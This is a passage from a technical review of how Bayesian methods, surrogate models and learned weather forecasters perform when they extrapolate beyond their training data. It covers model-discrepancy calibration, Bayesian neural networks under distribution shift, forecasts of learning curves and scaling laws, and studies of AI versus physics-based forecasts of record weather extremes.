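GeoQ treated 58% of the points on the wavy curve as supported, and its bound held for all of them. Overall coverage was 80%, so the bound held for only about half of the points it flagged. In this test, the flag was a better warning than the error estimate. The weather test, which used the ten days immediately after 150 days of training data, provides little evidence about the flag because GeoQ never raised it.

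The five measurements show why an error estimate needs such a flag. Suppose the surrogate continues the straight line through its last two training points. If we hide the last measurement, the error at $x = 4$, one unit past the remaining data, is 0.2. If we hide the last two, the distance is two units and the error is 0.6. If we hide three, the distance is three units and the error is 1.2. These are the only tests at $x = 4$ that the data allow. To estimate the error at $x = 10$, six units past the full data, we have to extrapolate from these errors. If we assume that error grows in proportion to distance, the last test gives an estimate of 2.4, but the true error is 4.2.

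### How often real queries leave the range

All of these experiments measure the error at queries that the researchers chose. A user's average error also depends on how often such queries come up. If a share $p$ of the queries is outside the range and the error there is $k$ times as large as inside, the average error is

$$1 - p + kp$$

times the in-range error. For the reactor's overpotential, $k$ is 27.7. If one query in a hundred is outside, the average error rises by 27%, and if one in ten is, it more than triples. None of these studies measured $p$ for real users.

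The share of queries that fall outside the training range probably varies a lot with the task. An engineer who checks small changes to a proven design may never leave the range. A search for record performance moves toward the edges of the range, and an MCMC chain can spend most of its time outside it if the surrogate falsely appears to fit the data there. A low average error can also hide the errors that matter most, as it did for the Category 5 storms.

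In most of these tests, the simulator's output is taken as the true answer. Verrinder and Markham have not yet compared their predictions with real lasers, a comparison that would include the simulator's error as well as the surrogate's. The reactor solver returns a concentration at 950 K whether or not the reactor could run at that temperature. The simulator may also be less accurate under such conditions, and comparing a surrogate with it would not reveal this.

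## Experiments on whether Bayesian uncertainty warns of a wrong extrapolation

Bayesian inference can mislead when the simulator is slightly wrong, even if the Markov chain runs on the simulator directly instead of on a surrogate. The posterior then describes the parameters of a model that does not match reality. Researchers have tested whether the posterior's width still gives a useful warning, using toy problems with known answers, neural networks, and forecasts of how machine-learning systems improve with training.

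### A machine with friction

O'Hagan (2014), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, describes a test called the simple machine, from a study with Brynjarsdóttir. The machine turns an amount of effort $x$ into an amount of work. The simulator assumes a constant rate, $y = \beta x$. The real machine loses some work to friction and follows

$$\zeta(x) = \frac{0.65\,x}{1 + 0.05\,x} .$$

The parameter $\beta$ is the rate at very low effort, where friction hardly matters, and its true value is 0.65. At $x = 4$ the real output is 17% below what the machine would produce without friction.

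O'Hagan fitted the straight line to noisy measurements from three ranges of $x$. The table gives the posterior mean of $\beta$, with its standard deviation in brackets.

| Measurements | $x$ from 0.1 to 2 | $x$ from 0.1 to 4 | $x$ from 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
| 31 | 0.656 (0.038) | 0.570 (0.017) | 0.529 (0.011) |
| 91 | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |
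| unlimited | 0.605 (0) | 0.565 (0) | 0.529 (0) |

In the middle column, the true value is three standard deviations from the mean with 11 measurements and more than six with 91. As with the five measurements, extra data narrow the posterior around the slope of the best-fitting straight line, and that slope is not the physical parameter.

This confidence carries over to the predictions. With 91 measurements up to $x = 4$, the line predicts 3.43 at $x = 6$ with a standard deviation of 0.07, but the true output is 3.0. At $x = 20$ it predicts 11.4 with a standard deviation of 0.24, but the true output is 6.5.

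An analyst could notice the problem by comparing posteriors from different parts of the data, since a physical constant should not depend on where we measure it. The estimates from the lowest and highest ranges differ by nearly four standard deviations when each range has 91 measurements, but they agree well within their uncertainties when each has only 11.

O'Hagan's second example involves predicting the peak of a temperature curve. An object in a hot medium warms up, then cools as the medium cools. The simulator gives the object's temperature as $\theta_1 t\, e^{-\theta_2 t}$, while the true curve is $10t\,(1 + t^2/10)^{-1.5}$. The two curves have similar shapes, and the true one peaks at $t = 2.24$. Each row of the table uses 91 measurements.

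| Times measured | Predicted peak temperature | Predicted time of peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 1 | 19.42 (1.55) | 5.00 (0.47) |
| 0.2 to 2 | 14.75 (0.38) | 3.61 (0.13) |
| 0.4 to 4 | 11.85 (0.08) | 2.52 (0.04) |
| True value | 12.17 | 2.24 |

The first two sets of measurements stop before the peak, so the predictions made from them are extrapolations. These predictions have much wider posteriors and larger errors. The posterior width therefore gives some warning about which predictions are worse, but the error in the peak temperature is four to seven times the stated standard deviation in every row.

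### Adding a term for model discrepancy

In 2001 Kennedy and O'Hagan proposed a remedy that is still in wide use. It adds an unknown function $\delta$ for the model discrepancy, which for a physical parameter means the difference between reality and the simulator run at the true value. A measurement $z_i$ is then

$$z_i = \eta(x_i, \theta) + \delta(x_i) + \varepsilon_i ,$$

where $\eta$ is the simulator and $\varepsilon_i$ is the measurement error. The function $\delta$ gets a Gaussian process prior, usually with mean zero. MCMC samples it along with $\theta$. As *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model* (2017) explains, the discrepancy at a new input has a normal distribution for each sample, so the program can draw a value from it and add that to the simulator's output.

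For the simple machine, the extra term made the posterior of $\beta$ much wider and stopped it from getting worse with more data, though it still missed the true value. Predictions at $x = 1.5$, inside the range of the data, were good and improved with more measurements. At $x = 6$ the prediction was acceptable, but more data did not improve it because all the measurements were between 0 and 4. O'Hagan notes that predictions get worse at larger $x$.

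The data cannot separate the parameter from the discrepancy. At $x = 4$ the true output is 2.17. A slope of 0.65 with a discrepancy of $-0.43$ gives this value, and so does a slope of 0.50 with a discrepancy of $+0.17$. The same is true at every other $x$, because any slope $\beta$ matches reality exactly if $\delta(x) = \zeta(x) - \beta x$. Unlimited measurements would determine the sum $\beta x + \delta(x)$ inside the range, which is why interpolation works, but only the priors can determine how to divide that sum between the two terms.

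The division matters a great deal outside the training range, because the discrepancy term returns to zero far from the data and the central prediction comes from the simulator alone. At $x = 20$, a slope of 0.65 gives 13 and a slope of 0.50 gives 10, while the true output is 6.5. The physically correct slope, 0.65, gives the worse prediction because friction has a larger effect at high effort and nothing in the model accounts for it there.

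We can add the same kind of discrepancy term to the straight line through the five measurements. With a prior standard deviation of 1 and a length scale of 2, the 95% interval at $x = 10$ widens from $13.8 \pm 5.4$ to $13.9 \pm 8.1$, which includes the true value of 20. At $x = 20$ the interval is $27.9 \pm 16.9$, which still excludes the true value of 60. If we raise the prior standard deviation to 5, the interval at $x = 10$ becomes about $14 \pm 28$. The central prediction hardly moves in any of these cases. The term widens the interval by an amount that depends mainly on the prior, but it doesn't indicate that the curve bends upwards.

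### Putting knowledge into the discrepancy

O'Hagan and Brynjarsdóttir then used what an engineer would know about friction. They required the discrepancy to have zero value and zero slope at $x = 0$, and to be decreasing at $x = 0.5$ and $x = 1.5$. The first two conditions make $\beta$ the slope of the real curve at the origin, which is its physical definition. The other two rule out explanations in which friction adds work.

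O'Hagan concludes that better knowledge of the discrepancy improves the chance of getting both the parameter and the extrapolation right. Extrapolation requires more of this knowledge than estimating the parameter does, because the four conditions describe friction at low effort, and a prediction at $x = 20$ also depends on how friction behaves at that effort.

Other statisticians have looked for conditions that at least give the parameter a unique answer. Li and Xiong (2022), in *Physical Parameter Calibration*, split the discrepancy at a trial value $\theta$ into two parts,

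$$\delta(x, \theta) = \alpha(x) + b(x)\,(\theta - \theta^p),$$

where $\theta^p$ is the true parameter. The first part remains even at the true value, and the second comes from using a wrong one. They prove that the data determine $\theta^p$ if the analyst fixes the average of $\alpha$ over some region in advance, provided the average of $b$ there is not zero. If no information is available, they suggest setting the average of $\alpha$ to zero.

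For the simple machine between 0 and 4, the default of zero gives a unique but wrong answer, $\beta = 0.575$, which is hardly better than the ordinary fit. To recover the true value of 0.65, the analyst would need to know beforehand that friction costs an average of 0.15 units of work in that range. *Physical Parameter Calibration* acknowledges that the answer depends on such knowledge, and it uses a positive constant to allow for air resistance in an experiment with a falling ball.

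A Bayesian version followed in November 2026. *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation* (Li and Xiong, 2026) adds a third part for effects that are not proportional to the error in $\theta$, and samples all the unknowns with MCMC. Li and Xiong applied the method to the heat resistance of multilayer mirrors for making computer chips. They report accurate predictions at temperatures far above those in the training data, where existing methods did much worse, and attribute this to better estimates of the physical parameters. That explanation makes sense if the discrepancy stays small at high temperatures. In the simple machine the discrepancy grows, so a better estimate of $\beta$ would not have helped.

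*Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) still describes a Gaussian process as a flexible and widely used model of the discrepancy, and says that including one helps prevent biased parameter estimates. The simple machine example suggests that a generic discrepancy term prevents false precision, but that removing the bias takes specific knowledge about what the simulator leaves out.

### Neural networks with a posterior over their weights

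The simple machine has one parameter, and no value of it fits reality. A neural network has the opposite problem, with so many weights that the data don't determine all of them. A Bayesian neural network gives every weight a prior and averages its predictions over samples from the posterior.

Most users only approximate this posterior because sampling it takes so much computation. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on 512 specialised processors to find out what the posterior itself predicts. For one test they used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and drew 720 samples of 70,248 leapfrog steps each. The run took as much computation as 60 million passes through the data in ordinary training.

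On images like those in the training data, the Bayesian average was more accurate than either an ordinary network or an ensemble of 50 networks, and it gave the correct classes higher probabilities. On test images corrupted in 16 ways, each at five intensities, it was the worst of the methods compared, and at high intensities a single ordinary network beat it.

Imperfect sampling could be part of the reason. About 91% of the predicted probabilities had an $\hat R$ below 1.1, but $\hat R$ was very large for some individual weights, so the chains had not fully explored the posterior. However, a second paper found a cause that better sampling would not remove.

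*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) compares the Bayesian average with the single most probable set of weights (the MAP solution), which is close to what ordinary training finds. The Bayesian average was over five percentage points more accurate on familiar CIFAR-10 images, but on heavily pixelated ones it was only 44% accurate, compared with 69% for the MAP solution.

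Their explanation starts with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in which the corner pixels are always black. A unit in the first layer computes

$$\phi\Big(\sum_i w_i x_i + b\Big),$$

where $\phi$ is the activation and $x_i$ is the brightness of pixel $i$. If pixel $k$ is zero in every training image, its weight $w_k$ never affects a prediction, so the likelihood is the same for all values of $w_k$. With an independent prior on that weight, the posterior equals the prior,

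$$p(w_k \mid \text{data}) = p(w_k).$$

Each posterior sample therefore contains a random value of $w_k$. The MAP solution uses the most probable value, which is zero for the usual priors.

Suppose the prior standard deviation is 0.3 and a corruption gives 100 of these pixels a brightness of 0.5. Their combined contribution to the unit's sum then has a standard deviation of $0.3 \times 0.5 \times \sqrt{100} = 1.5$. If the rest of the sum is zero, a ReLU unit should output zero, and with the MAP solution it still does. But its average output over the posterior is 0.6, because ReLU sets negative sums to zero and keeps positive ones.

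In a model that is linear in its parameters, the positive and negative contributions would cancel when averaged. Bayesian linear regression and Gaussian processes therefore mostly avoid this loss of accuracy, although their intervals still widen.

The problem also arises when two inputs are always equal in the training data. The data then determine only the sum of their weights, and the difference between the weights keeps its prior spread, which affects predictions once the two inputs differ. Izmailov and colleagues prove this for any direction in which the training inputs do not vary. In their test on MNIST, noise along the 50 directions in which the training images vary least reduced the accuracy of the Bayesian average much more than that of the MAP solution. Noise along the 50 directions of greatest variation affected both about equally.

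### When lower accuracy comes with lower confidence

Lower accuracy on unfamiliar inputs does less harm if the network also becomes less confident. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* tests this by mixing familiar images with images from other collections and using low confidence to identify the unfamiliar ones. The score, called the AUC, is the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets lower confidence than a random familiar one, so guessing scores 0.5.

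| Method | Unfamiliar photographs (CIFAR-100) | House numbers (SVHN) |
|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.857 | 0.881 |
| Ensemble of networks | 0.853 | 0.853 |
| ODIN (specialised detector) | 0.858 | 0.967 |
| Mahalanobis distance (specialised detector) | 0.882 | 0.991 |

The Bayesian network's uncertainty was a slightly better warning than the ensemble's, even though the network's predictions on corrupted images were worse. For house numbers, which look nothing like the training photographs, a method based on distance from the training data did far better than either.

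The proposed remedy for the loss of accuracy is to change the prior on the first-layer weights to a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance $\alpha \Sigma + \epsilon I$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs and $\epsilon$ is small. Weights along directions that hardly vary in the data then stay close to zero. The new prior improved accuracy under most corruptions and made the Bayesian average competitive with ensembles. However, the MAP solution was still better on CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast, and the new prior alone helped little for one type of network on MNIST.

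The new prior also amounts to assuming that inputs which never varied in training do not matter. This is reasonable for the corner pixels in images of handwritten digits. But if an engineer trains a surrogate with the temperature fixed at 300 K and later queries it at 400 K, a network whose output does not depend on temperature would return a confident prediction without any data on the effect of temperature. The random weights of the ordinary prior would at least have widened the spread of the predictions.

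Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, make the prior depend on the new inputs as well as the training inputs, so that its uncertainty grows when the new inputs are far from the training data. They train this prior on small random subsets of the training data, treating the differences between subsets as examples of shift. They report substantially better uncertainty estimates on artificial and real data. Because the subsets come from the original data, they contain no examples of how predictions fail outside its range.

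Choosing the training scheme that predicts familiar data best can also weaken the warning. *Beliefs Beyond Posteriors* (2026) compares networks that learn a distribution over weights under two schemes, one that ties the spread of the distribution to an approximate posterior and one that leaves it free. The free version predicted familiar data better, but its spread separated shifted inputs from familiar ones with an AUC of only 0.58 to 0.74, compared with 0.88 to 0.95 for the tied version. When the researchers kept the free network's learned features and fitted a Bayesian linear regression to them, the AUC rose to between 0.78 and 0.94. The features still contained most of the information about unfamiliarity, but the free training had removed it from the spread.

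### Forecasting the rest of a training run

Machine-learning engineers often need to know whether a half-finished training run is worth continuing. The learning curve records the model's accuracy after each pass through the training set, and engineers can use the first part of the curve to forecast the rest. This is a convenient test of Bayesian extrapolation because every finished run shows whether the forecast was right.

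Domhan, Springenberg and Hutter introduced an MCMC method for this in 2015. They described a learning curve as a weighted sum of 11 standard growth curves plus noise,

$$y_t = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k f_k(t \mid \theta_k) + \varepsilon_t ,$$

and sampled the weights $w_k$, the shape parameters $\theta_k$ and the noise level. The prior was flat apart from some hard limits, such as the rule that a curve must end higher than it starts. Continuing each sampled curve gives a predictive distribution for the final accuracy. The method stops a run if the probability that it will beat the best run so far is 5% or less.

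Adriaensen, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Bayesian Learning Curve Extrapolation using Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, point out that almost all the curves this flat prior allows are impossible, for example because accuracy exceeds 100%. They replace it with a narrower prior that uses three growth curves and keeps every value between 0 and 1. One of the three is the power law $c - a t^{-\alpha}$, which rises quickly at first and then levels off.

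They also replaced the Markov chain with a prior-data fitted network, a neural network that learns to approximate Bayesian inference. They drew 10 million artificial curves from the prior, cut each one off at a random point, and trained the network to predict a probability distribution for the rest. A network that reached the lowest possible average loss on this task would output exactly the posterior predictive distribution. Training the largest network took about eight hours, after which it can make a forecast in a single pass.

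In the first comparison, both methods used the narrower prior and forecast 10,000 new curves drawn from it. The table gives the average log-likelihood of the unseen part of each curve. Higher values are better.

| Share of curve observed | Best MCMC setting (103 s per curve) | Small network (0.006 s) | Large network (0.05 s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.64 | 1.65 | 1.76 |
| 20% | 1.96 | 2.04 | 2.13 |
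| 40% | 2.29 | 2.35 | 2.40 |
| 80% | 2.49 | 2.49 | 2.52 |

The small network was more than 15,000 times faster than the best MCMC setting and scored slightly higher. The large network was about 2,000 times faster than MCMC and scored higher still. Because the curves came from the prior, the exact posterior would have the highest expected score. MCMC therefore scored lower because it sampled the posterior inaccurately, even with 100 linked chains of 4,500 steps each, and not because of a flaw in Bayesian inference.

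Adriaensen and colleagues then used 20,000 real learning curves from four collections. The large network did about as well as MCMC with the same prior on one of the collections, and better on the other three. Using the network to stop poor runs early made the search for a good model two to six times faster on 45 of 53 tasks.

The exception was NAS-Bench-201, a collection of image-recognition runs whose curves change from bending upwards to bending downwards partway through. The narrower prior contains no similar curves. The original MCMC method, with its 11 growth curves, gave the best forecasts when little of the curve was visible, although it did worse on the other three collections. Forecast-based early stopping failed on all three NAS-Bench-201 tasks, but so did simple rules that do not use forecasts.

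A prior-data fitted network is itself a surrogate model, and its training range is the set of curves that the prior can produce. A real curve of a different shape lies outside this range, so no training examples determine the network's output for it. MCMC would at least find the closest curves that the prior allows, and the analyst could see how poorly they fit.

### Scaling laws and curves that turn upwards

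A scaling law describes how a model's error falls as developers increase its size or its training data. The simplest is a power law, $y = a x^{-b}$, where $y$ is the error and $x$ is, for example, the amount of data. Developers use these curves to decide whether a much larger model is worth its cost, so an overconfident forecast can waste money.

In some curves, the error falls, rises for a while and then falls again, a pattern called double descent. In *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a network on 1.6 million artificial curves that include sudden changes of slope and rising stretches. They compared it with MCMC fits of several formulas, keeping each chain short so that the computing times were similar. Chains up to 20 times as long improved the MCMC results only marginally.

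On 16 double-descent curves, the network's average log-likelihood was 2.57. MCMC on the simple power law scored $-10.56$, so it typically gave the true values about 500,000 times less probability density than the network did. This power law can only fall, so its posterior contained no rising curves, however uncertain its parameters were. MCMC on a formula made of several joined power laws, which can rise, scored 1.25, but when the observed part of a curve ended on a rise, it predicted that the error would keep rising indefinitely.

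Lee and colleagues also trained networks of the same design on different priors. This tests the effect of the prior more cleanly, because the inference method stays the same. The table again gives average log-likelihoods.

| Curves in the prior | Image tasks | Language tasks | Double descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power laws that level off | 2.54 | 1.57 | −1.71 |
| Curves that start flat and then fall | 2.90 | 2.83 | 2.01 |
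| Both | 2.90 | 2.92 | 1.20 |
| Both, with sudden changes of slope | 3.24 | 2.82 | 2.12 |
| All of these, with rising stretches | 3.33 | 2.77 | 2.57 |

Adding rising stretches helped most on double descent, as expected. On the language tasks, where the curves are simple, it lowered the score slightly because the network assigned probability to possibilities that never occurred. General-purpose Bayesian methods that don't build in scaling laws did much worse. For example, a Bayesian linear regression on neural-network features scored $-96$ on double descent.

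The researchers adjusted their prior by hand until its curves looked like real curves from various fields. This is a legitimate way to put knowledge into a prior, but it makes the test easier than forecasting a kind of curve nobody has seen before.

They also deliberately excluded later breaks from any artificial curve that was falling at the cut-off. They argue that a break with no earlier sign is too hard to predict, and that allowing for one would make every forecast excessively uncertain. The network therefore learned that a curve falling at the cut-off keeps falling. In one double-descent example, the observed part ended during the first fall, and the network missed the rise that followed. Its interval was narrow because the prior excluded such a rise, and the observed points could not have corrected this.

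The network's stated probabilities were closer to the actual frequencies than those of the other methods on three of four groups of curves, but they were still not close. The average squared gap between the network's probabilities and the frequencies ranged from 0.05 to 0.11, which corresponds to typical gaps of 23 to 34 percentage points. On the image tasks, MCMC with one of the simpler formulas did better, at 0.04.

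### When the width is informative

A narrow posterior is good evidence for an extrapolation only if we have an independent reason to believe the model still holds at the new input. The data alone cannot provide that reason, since 91 measurements of the simple machine produced a very precise and very wrong prediction at $x = 20$. In the scaling-law tests, that reason came from experience with many earlier curves, and the forecasts were good when the new curve resembled them.

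A wide posterior is easier to trust as a warning, because it means that even the models the analyst allowed give different or uncertain predictions. But the prior often determines the exact width. An analyst can check this by changing the prior on whatever the data cannot determine and repeating the calculation. For the five measurements, such a change more than tripled the width of the interval at $x = 10$, so neither width measures the likely error.

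Comparing interval widths within one model is often more reliable than taking any single width literally. The posterior was widest for the worst predictions of the peak temperature, and Bayesian networks were usually less confident about unfamiliar images. Even if all the intervals are too narrow, a user can rank predictions by width to decide which to check first with a new simulator run or measurement.

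## Weather forecasts of record-breaking events

Weather forecasting provides the largest real-world test of learned models against a physics-based simulator. Both kinds of model forecast the whole globe, and forecasters can check the results within days. To predict a town's hottest July day in decades, a model must go beyond anything in the local data, so one year of weather contains many thousands of small tests of extrapolation. Three studies from 2026 used such records to compare the two kinds of model, and their results differ on which is better.

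### Errors that grow with the margin

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the high-resolution model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). HRES is a simulator that solves the equations of atmospheric motion. The learned models were trained on ERA5, the same reconstruction of past weather used in the cyclone experiment.

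The researchers divided the world's land outside Antarctica into 244,450 grid cells. For each cell and calendar month, they found the highest temperature, lowest temperature and highest wind speed in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. Any more extreme value in 2020 counted as a record. This gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Each cell and time counts separately, so a single heatwave can account for many records.

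Across all 2020 weather, the learned models were mostly more accurate than HRES. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors at nearly every lead time (how far ahead the forecast is made). The learned models predicted too few records and underestimated their intensity, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the old record was broken. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a soft cap on the predictions. They found the same pattern for 2018.

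The researchers' explanation is that learned models interpolate between past weather patterns, while physical laws still hold in conditions nobody has observed. Sebastian Engelke, one of them, makes the same argument in the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology press release *Physics-based Weather Models More Reliable Than AI for Extreme Events* (2026).

### What a perfect forecast of the average would do

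Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (October 2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, and Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (October 2026), in *Beyond the record*, dispute this explanation. They point out that GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi each give a single forecast, and that training with squared error teaches a model to predict the average of everything that could follow from today's weather. A record is usually one of the more extreme possibilities, so the average should fall short of it.

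A small calculation shows by how much. Suppose a temperature, measured from its normal value, is the sum of a predictable part $S$ and an unpredictable part $N$. The two are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The best possible forecast of the average is $S$. If the outcome turns out to be $y$, the average forecast in such cases was

$$\mathbb{E}[S \mid S + N = y] = \frac{\text{Var}(S)}{\text{Var}(S) + \text{Var}(N)}\, y = \frac{y}{2} .$$

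When the outcome is 3, a perfect forecast of the mean therefore averages 1.5. On average, it falls short by 1 when the outcome is 2 and by 2 when the outcome is 4, so the error grows in proportion to the outcome even though nothing caps the forecast. The forecast also predicts too few extremes, exceeding 3 in 0.13% of cases, while the outcome does so in 1.7%.

Both patterns appear in the results of Zhang and colleagues, so neither proves that a model cannot extrapolate. The shortfall comes from choosing the cases by their outcome. If we instead choose the cases with a forecast of 1.5, their outcomes average 1.5.

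In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) show that this kind of selection can make a bad forecast look better than a perfect one. In a simulation, they compared a perfect forecast of the average with an "extremist" forecast that always added 2.5 to it. Over all cases, the mean squared error was 0.67 for the perfect forecast and 6.96 for the extremist. On the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist had the lower error, 1.61 compared with 2.12.

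However, selection does not fully explain why HRES did better on the records. A single run of a simulator is like $S + N'$, where $N'$ is the run's own unpredictable part. Such runs predict extremes about as often as they occur, but $N'$ is unrelated to the real $N$, so when the outcome is 3, the runs also average 1.5. Their typical error is then 1.9, compared with 1.7 for the forecast of the average.

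Wessel and colleagues found that HRES was above the average of ECMWF's set of simulator runs for more than 80% of heat records. They attribute this to HRES being a single run, which does not shrink towards the average. But in the simple calculation, a single run would be above the average only half the time. HRES may have had better information about the records, or something in common with the data that defined them.

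### Which data count as the truth

No instrument measures the temperature of a whole grid cell, so researchers compare forecasts with a reconstruction, such as ERA5 or the HRES analysis, which is the estimate of current weather that each HRES forecast starts from. Zhang and colleagues followed common practice: they scored the learned models against ERA5 and scored HRES against its own analysis.

Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2020 on a coarser grid and scored every model against both. The table shows the typical error (root mean square, in °C) of two-day forecasts for the same heat records.

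| Model | Scored against ERA5 | Scored against the HRES analysis |
|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 | 0.87 |
| GraphCast | 1.42 | 1.40 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 | 1.42 |
| FuXi | 1.42 | 1.49 |

HRES scores best when each model is evaluated against its own reference, with 0.87 compared with 1.42 or more for the other models. It also scores best when all models are evaluated against the HRES analysis, but worst when they are all evaluated against ERA5. The forecasts and the records are the same in both columns.

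Zhang and colleagues had anticipated some of these objections. They tested operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather against HRES and scored all three against the HRES analysis. HRES was still more accurate on record-breaking events, even though this version of GraphCast had been fine-tuned on data that included the test year. They also compared GraphCast and HRES on cases where both had forecast a record, which avoids selecting cases by outcome, and HRES again did better.

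But the ranking there depends on the reference too. In a similar test by Van Velthoven and colleagues, GraphCast had a smaller error than HRES against ERA5 (1.07 °C versus 1.31 °C) but a larger one against the HRES analysis (1.09 °C versus 0.90 °C). These temperature results therefore do not establish which model extrapolates better.

The case for HRES is stronger for wind, where it had the smallest errors on observed records with either reference. Some of that advantage may come from selecting only observed records for evaluation, which favors a model that predicts too many records. HRES forecast 4,438 wind records two days ahead, while ERA5 contained 2,676.

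### Scores that include false alarms

A fairer test asks each model for probabilities and scores them on every day, whether or not a record fell. The simplest such score is the Brier score. If a model gives a record the probability $p$, its score is

$$(p - o)^2 ,$$

where $o$ is 1 if the record falls and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the record falls and 0.81 if it doesn't.

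The Brier score ignores how far the temperature goes past the old record. The threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score (twCRPS) takes this into account by adding up Brier scores for every temperature above the old record $r$:

$$\text{twCRPS} = \int_r^\infty \big(F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}\big)^2\, dz .$$

Here $F(z)$ is the forecast probability that the temperature will be at most $z$, and $\mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}$ is 1 if the actual temperature $y$ is at most $z$ and 0 otherwise.

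Van Velthoven and colleagues illustrate the score with an old record of 40 °C and a normally distributed forecast with a mean of 41 °C and a standard deviation of 1 °C, which gives an 84% probability of a new record.

| Actual temperature | Brier score | twCRPS (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| 41 °C | 0.03 | 0.23 |
| 43 °C | 0.03 | 1.45 |
| 38 °C | 0.71 | 0.60 |

The forecast gets a large penalty at 43 °C because it assigned so little probability to a temperature that high. It also gets a penalty at 38 °C, where it raised a false alarm. An evaluation restricted to actual records would leave out the last row, so it would not penalize forecasts for exaggerating.

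Both scores are proper, meaning forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probabilities they believe. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, the perfect forecast had a twCRPS of 0.018 for the highest 5% of outcomes, and the extremist forecast had 0.575.

Single-valued forecasts can also be scored this way once they are converted into probabilities. *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output* (2025) does this by statistically matching each model's forecasts to what happened, assuming only that a higher forecast should never lower the probability of a high outcome. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to HRES and the three learned models for 2020 and scores the results with the twCRPS. GraphCast and FuXi were the most informative about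 extremes in most settings, including at record thresholds.

This suggests that a forecast of the average can contain a useful warning even if it is below the old record. If GraphCast's forecast of 38 °C has often preceded 41 °C, a user can learn to treat it as a warning of 41 °C. But Biegert and colleagues matched and scored the forecasts on the same data, so the method would probably do somewhat worse on new records.

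### Learned models that forecast probabilities

Newer learned models produce an ensemble, a set of different forecasts for the same day, and the share of forecasts above the old record gives the probability of a new one. Zhang and colleagues expected these models to have similar trouble with records because they learn from the same historical data. Tandon (2026) reports in *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* that Engelke was more hopeful, saying that such models were more likely to capture records and that testing them was important.

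Wessel and colleagues tested two learned weather models, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, on 2022 temperatures over land. They compared these with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, which runs its simulator 50 times from slightly different starting states, and with a version of that ensemble that had a simple statistical correction to its average and spread, fitted to forecasts from 2018 and 2019. Weather services routinely make such corrections. A heat record was a temperature above the ERA5 maximum from 1979 to 2017 for the same place, month and hour, and the researchers treated the HRES analysis as the truth.

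| Ensemble | Heat records above every forecast in the ensemble | Improvement in Brier score for records, three days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | 39–45% | (baseline) |
| Physics-based, corrected | 9–16% | 14% |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | 21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 24% |

The ranges in the middle column cover lead times from half a day to five days. On 19 July 2022, the temperature in London was higher than in any of the 50 simulator runs started 36 hours earlier, or any of the 50 started 12 hours earlier. But the learned ensembles, especially WeatherGen, assigned substantial probability to temperatures close to the actual one.

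The corrected ensemble missed about as few records as the learned ones. So most of the simulator's misses came from a bias or too narrow a spread, which a simple correction can fix, and they aren't evidence that its physics failed in record heat. But the correction went too far, and the ensemble then predicted more records than occurred. The middle column doesn't reflect this because it includes only days with records. The Brier score includes all days, and the learned ensembles did clearly better on it.

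The choice of reference matters here as well. ERA5 had 622,799 heat records in 2022 and the HRES analysis had 795,818, but only 317,268 were in both. When Wessel and colleagues used ERA5 as the truth, most of the learned models' advantage disappeared, and the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score for records three days ahead. When they checked the forecasts against thermometers at 5,778 weather stations, the learned models did have an advantage, but a much smaller one than in the table. The learned ensembles improved the Brier score for records by 7 to 10% at three days, and 50 to 52% of the records were above all of their forecasts, compared with 62 to 63% for the physics-based ensemble.

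WeatherNext 2 is a set of neural networks with random variations, trained to score well on past weather, and WeatherGen turns random noise into possible forecasts. The physics-based ensemble varies its starting state and has no posterior for its parameters. The results support giving a predictive distribution instead of a single value, but they don't show that Bayesian inference with MCMC would have done as well, because none of these ensembles comes from MCMC over the parameters of a physical model.

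### Far beyond the old record

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested whether the advantage lasts when a record is broken by a wide margin. They used temperature and wind over land in 2022, with earlier records taken from ERA5 for 1979 to 2021. They measured each margin in standard deviations of the yearly extremes for that place and month. They tested four learned ensembles: WeatherNext 2, ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast and GenCast-mini, a small version of GenCast.

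For heat forecasts scored against ERA5 two days ahead, the learned ensembles had a twCRPS 18 to 34% better than the physics-based ensemble's at the old record. They were 55 to 62% better at two standard deviations beyond it. Ten days ahead, their advantage was 2 to 10% at the old record and 26 to 46% at two standard deviations beyond it.

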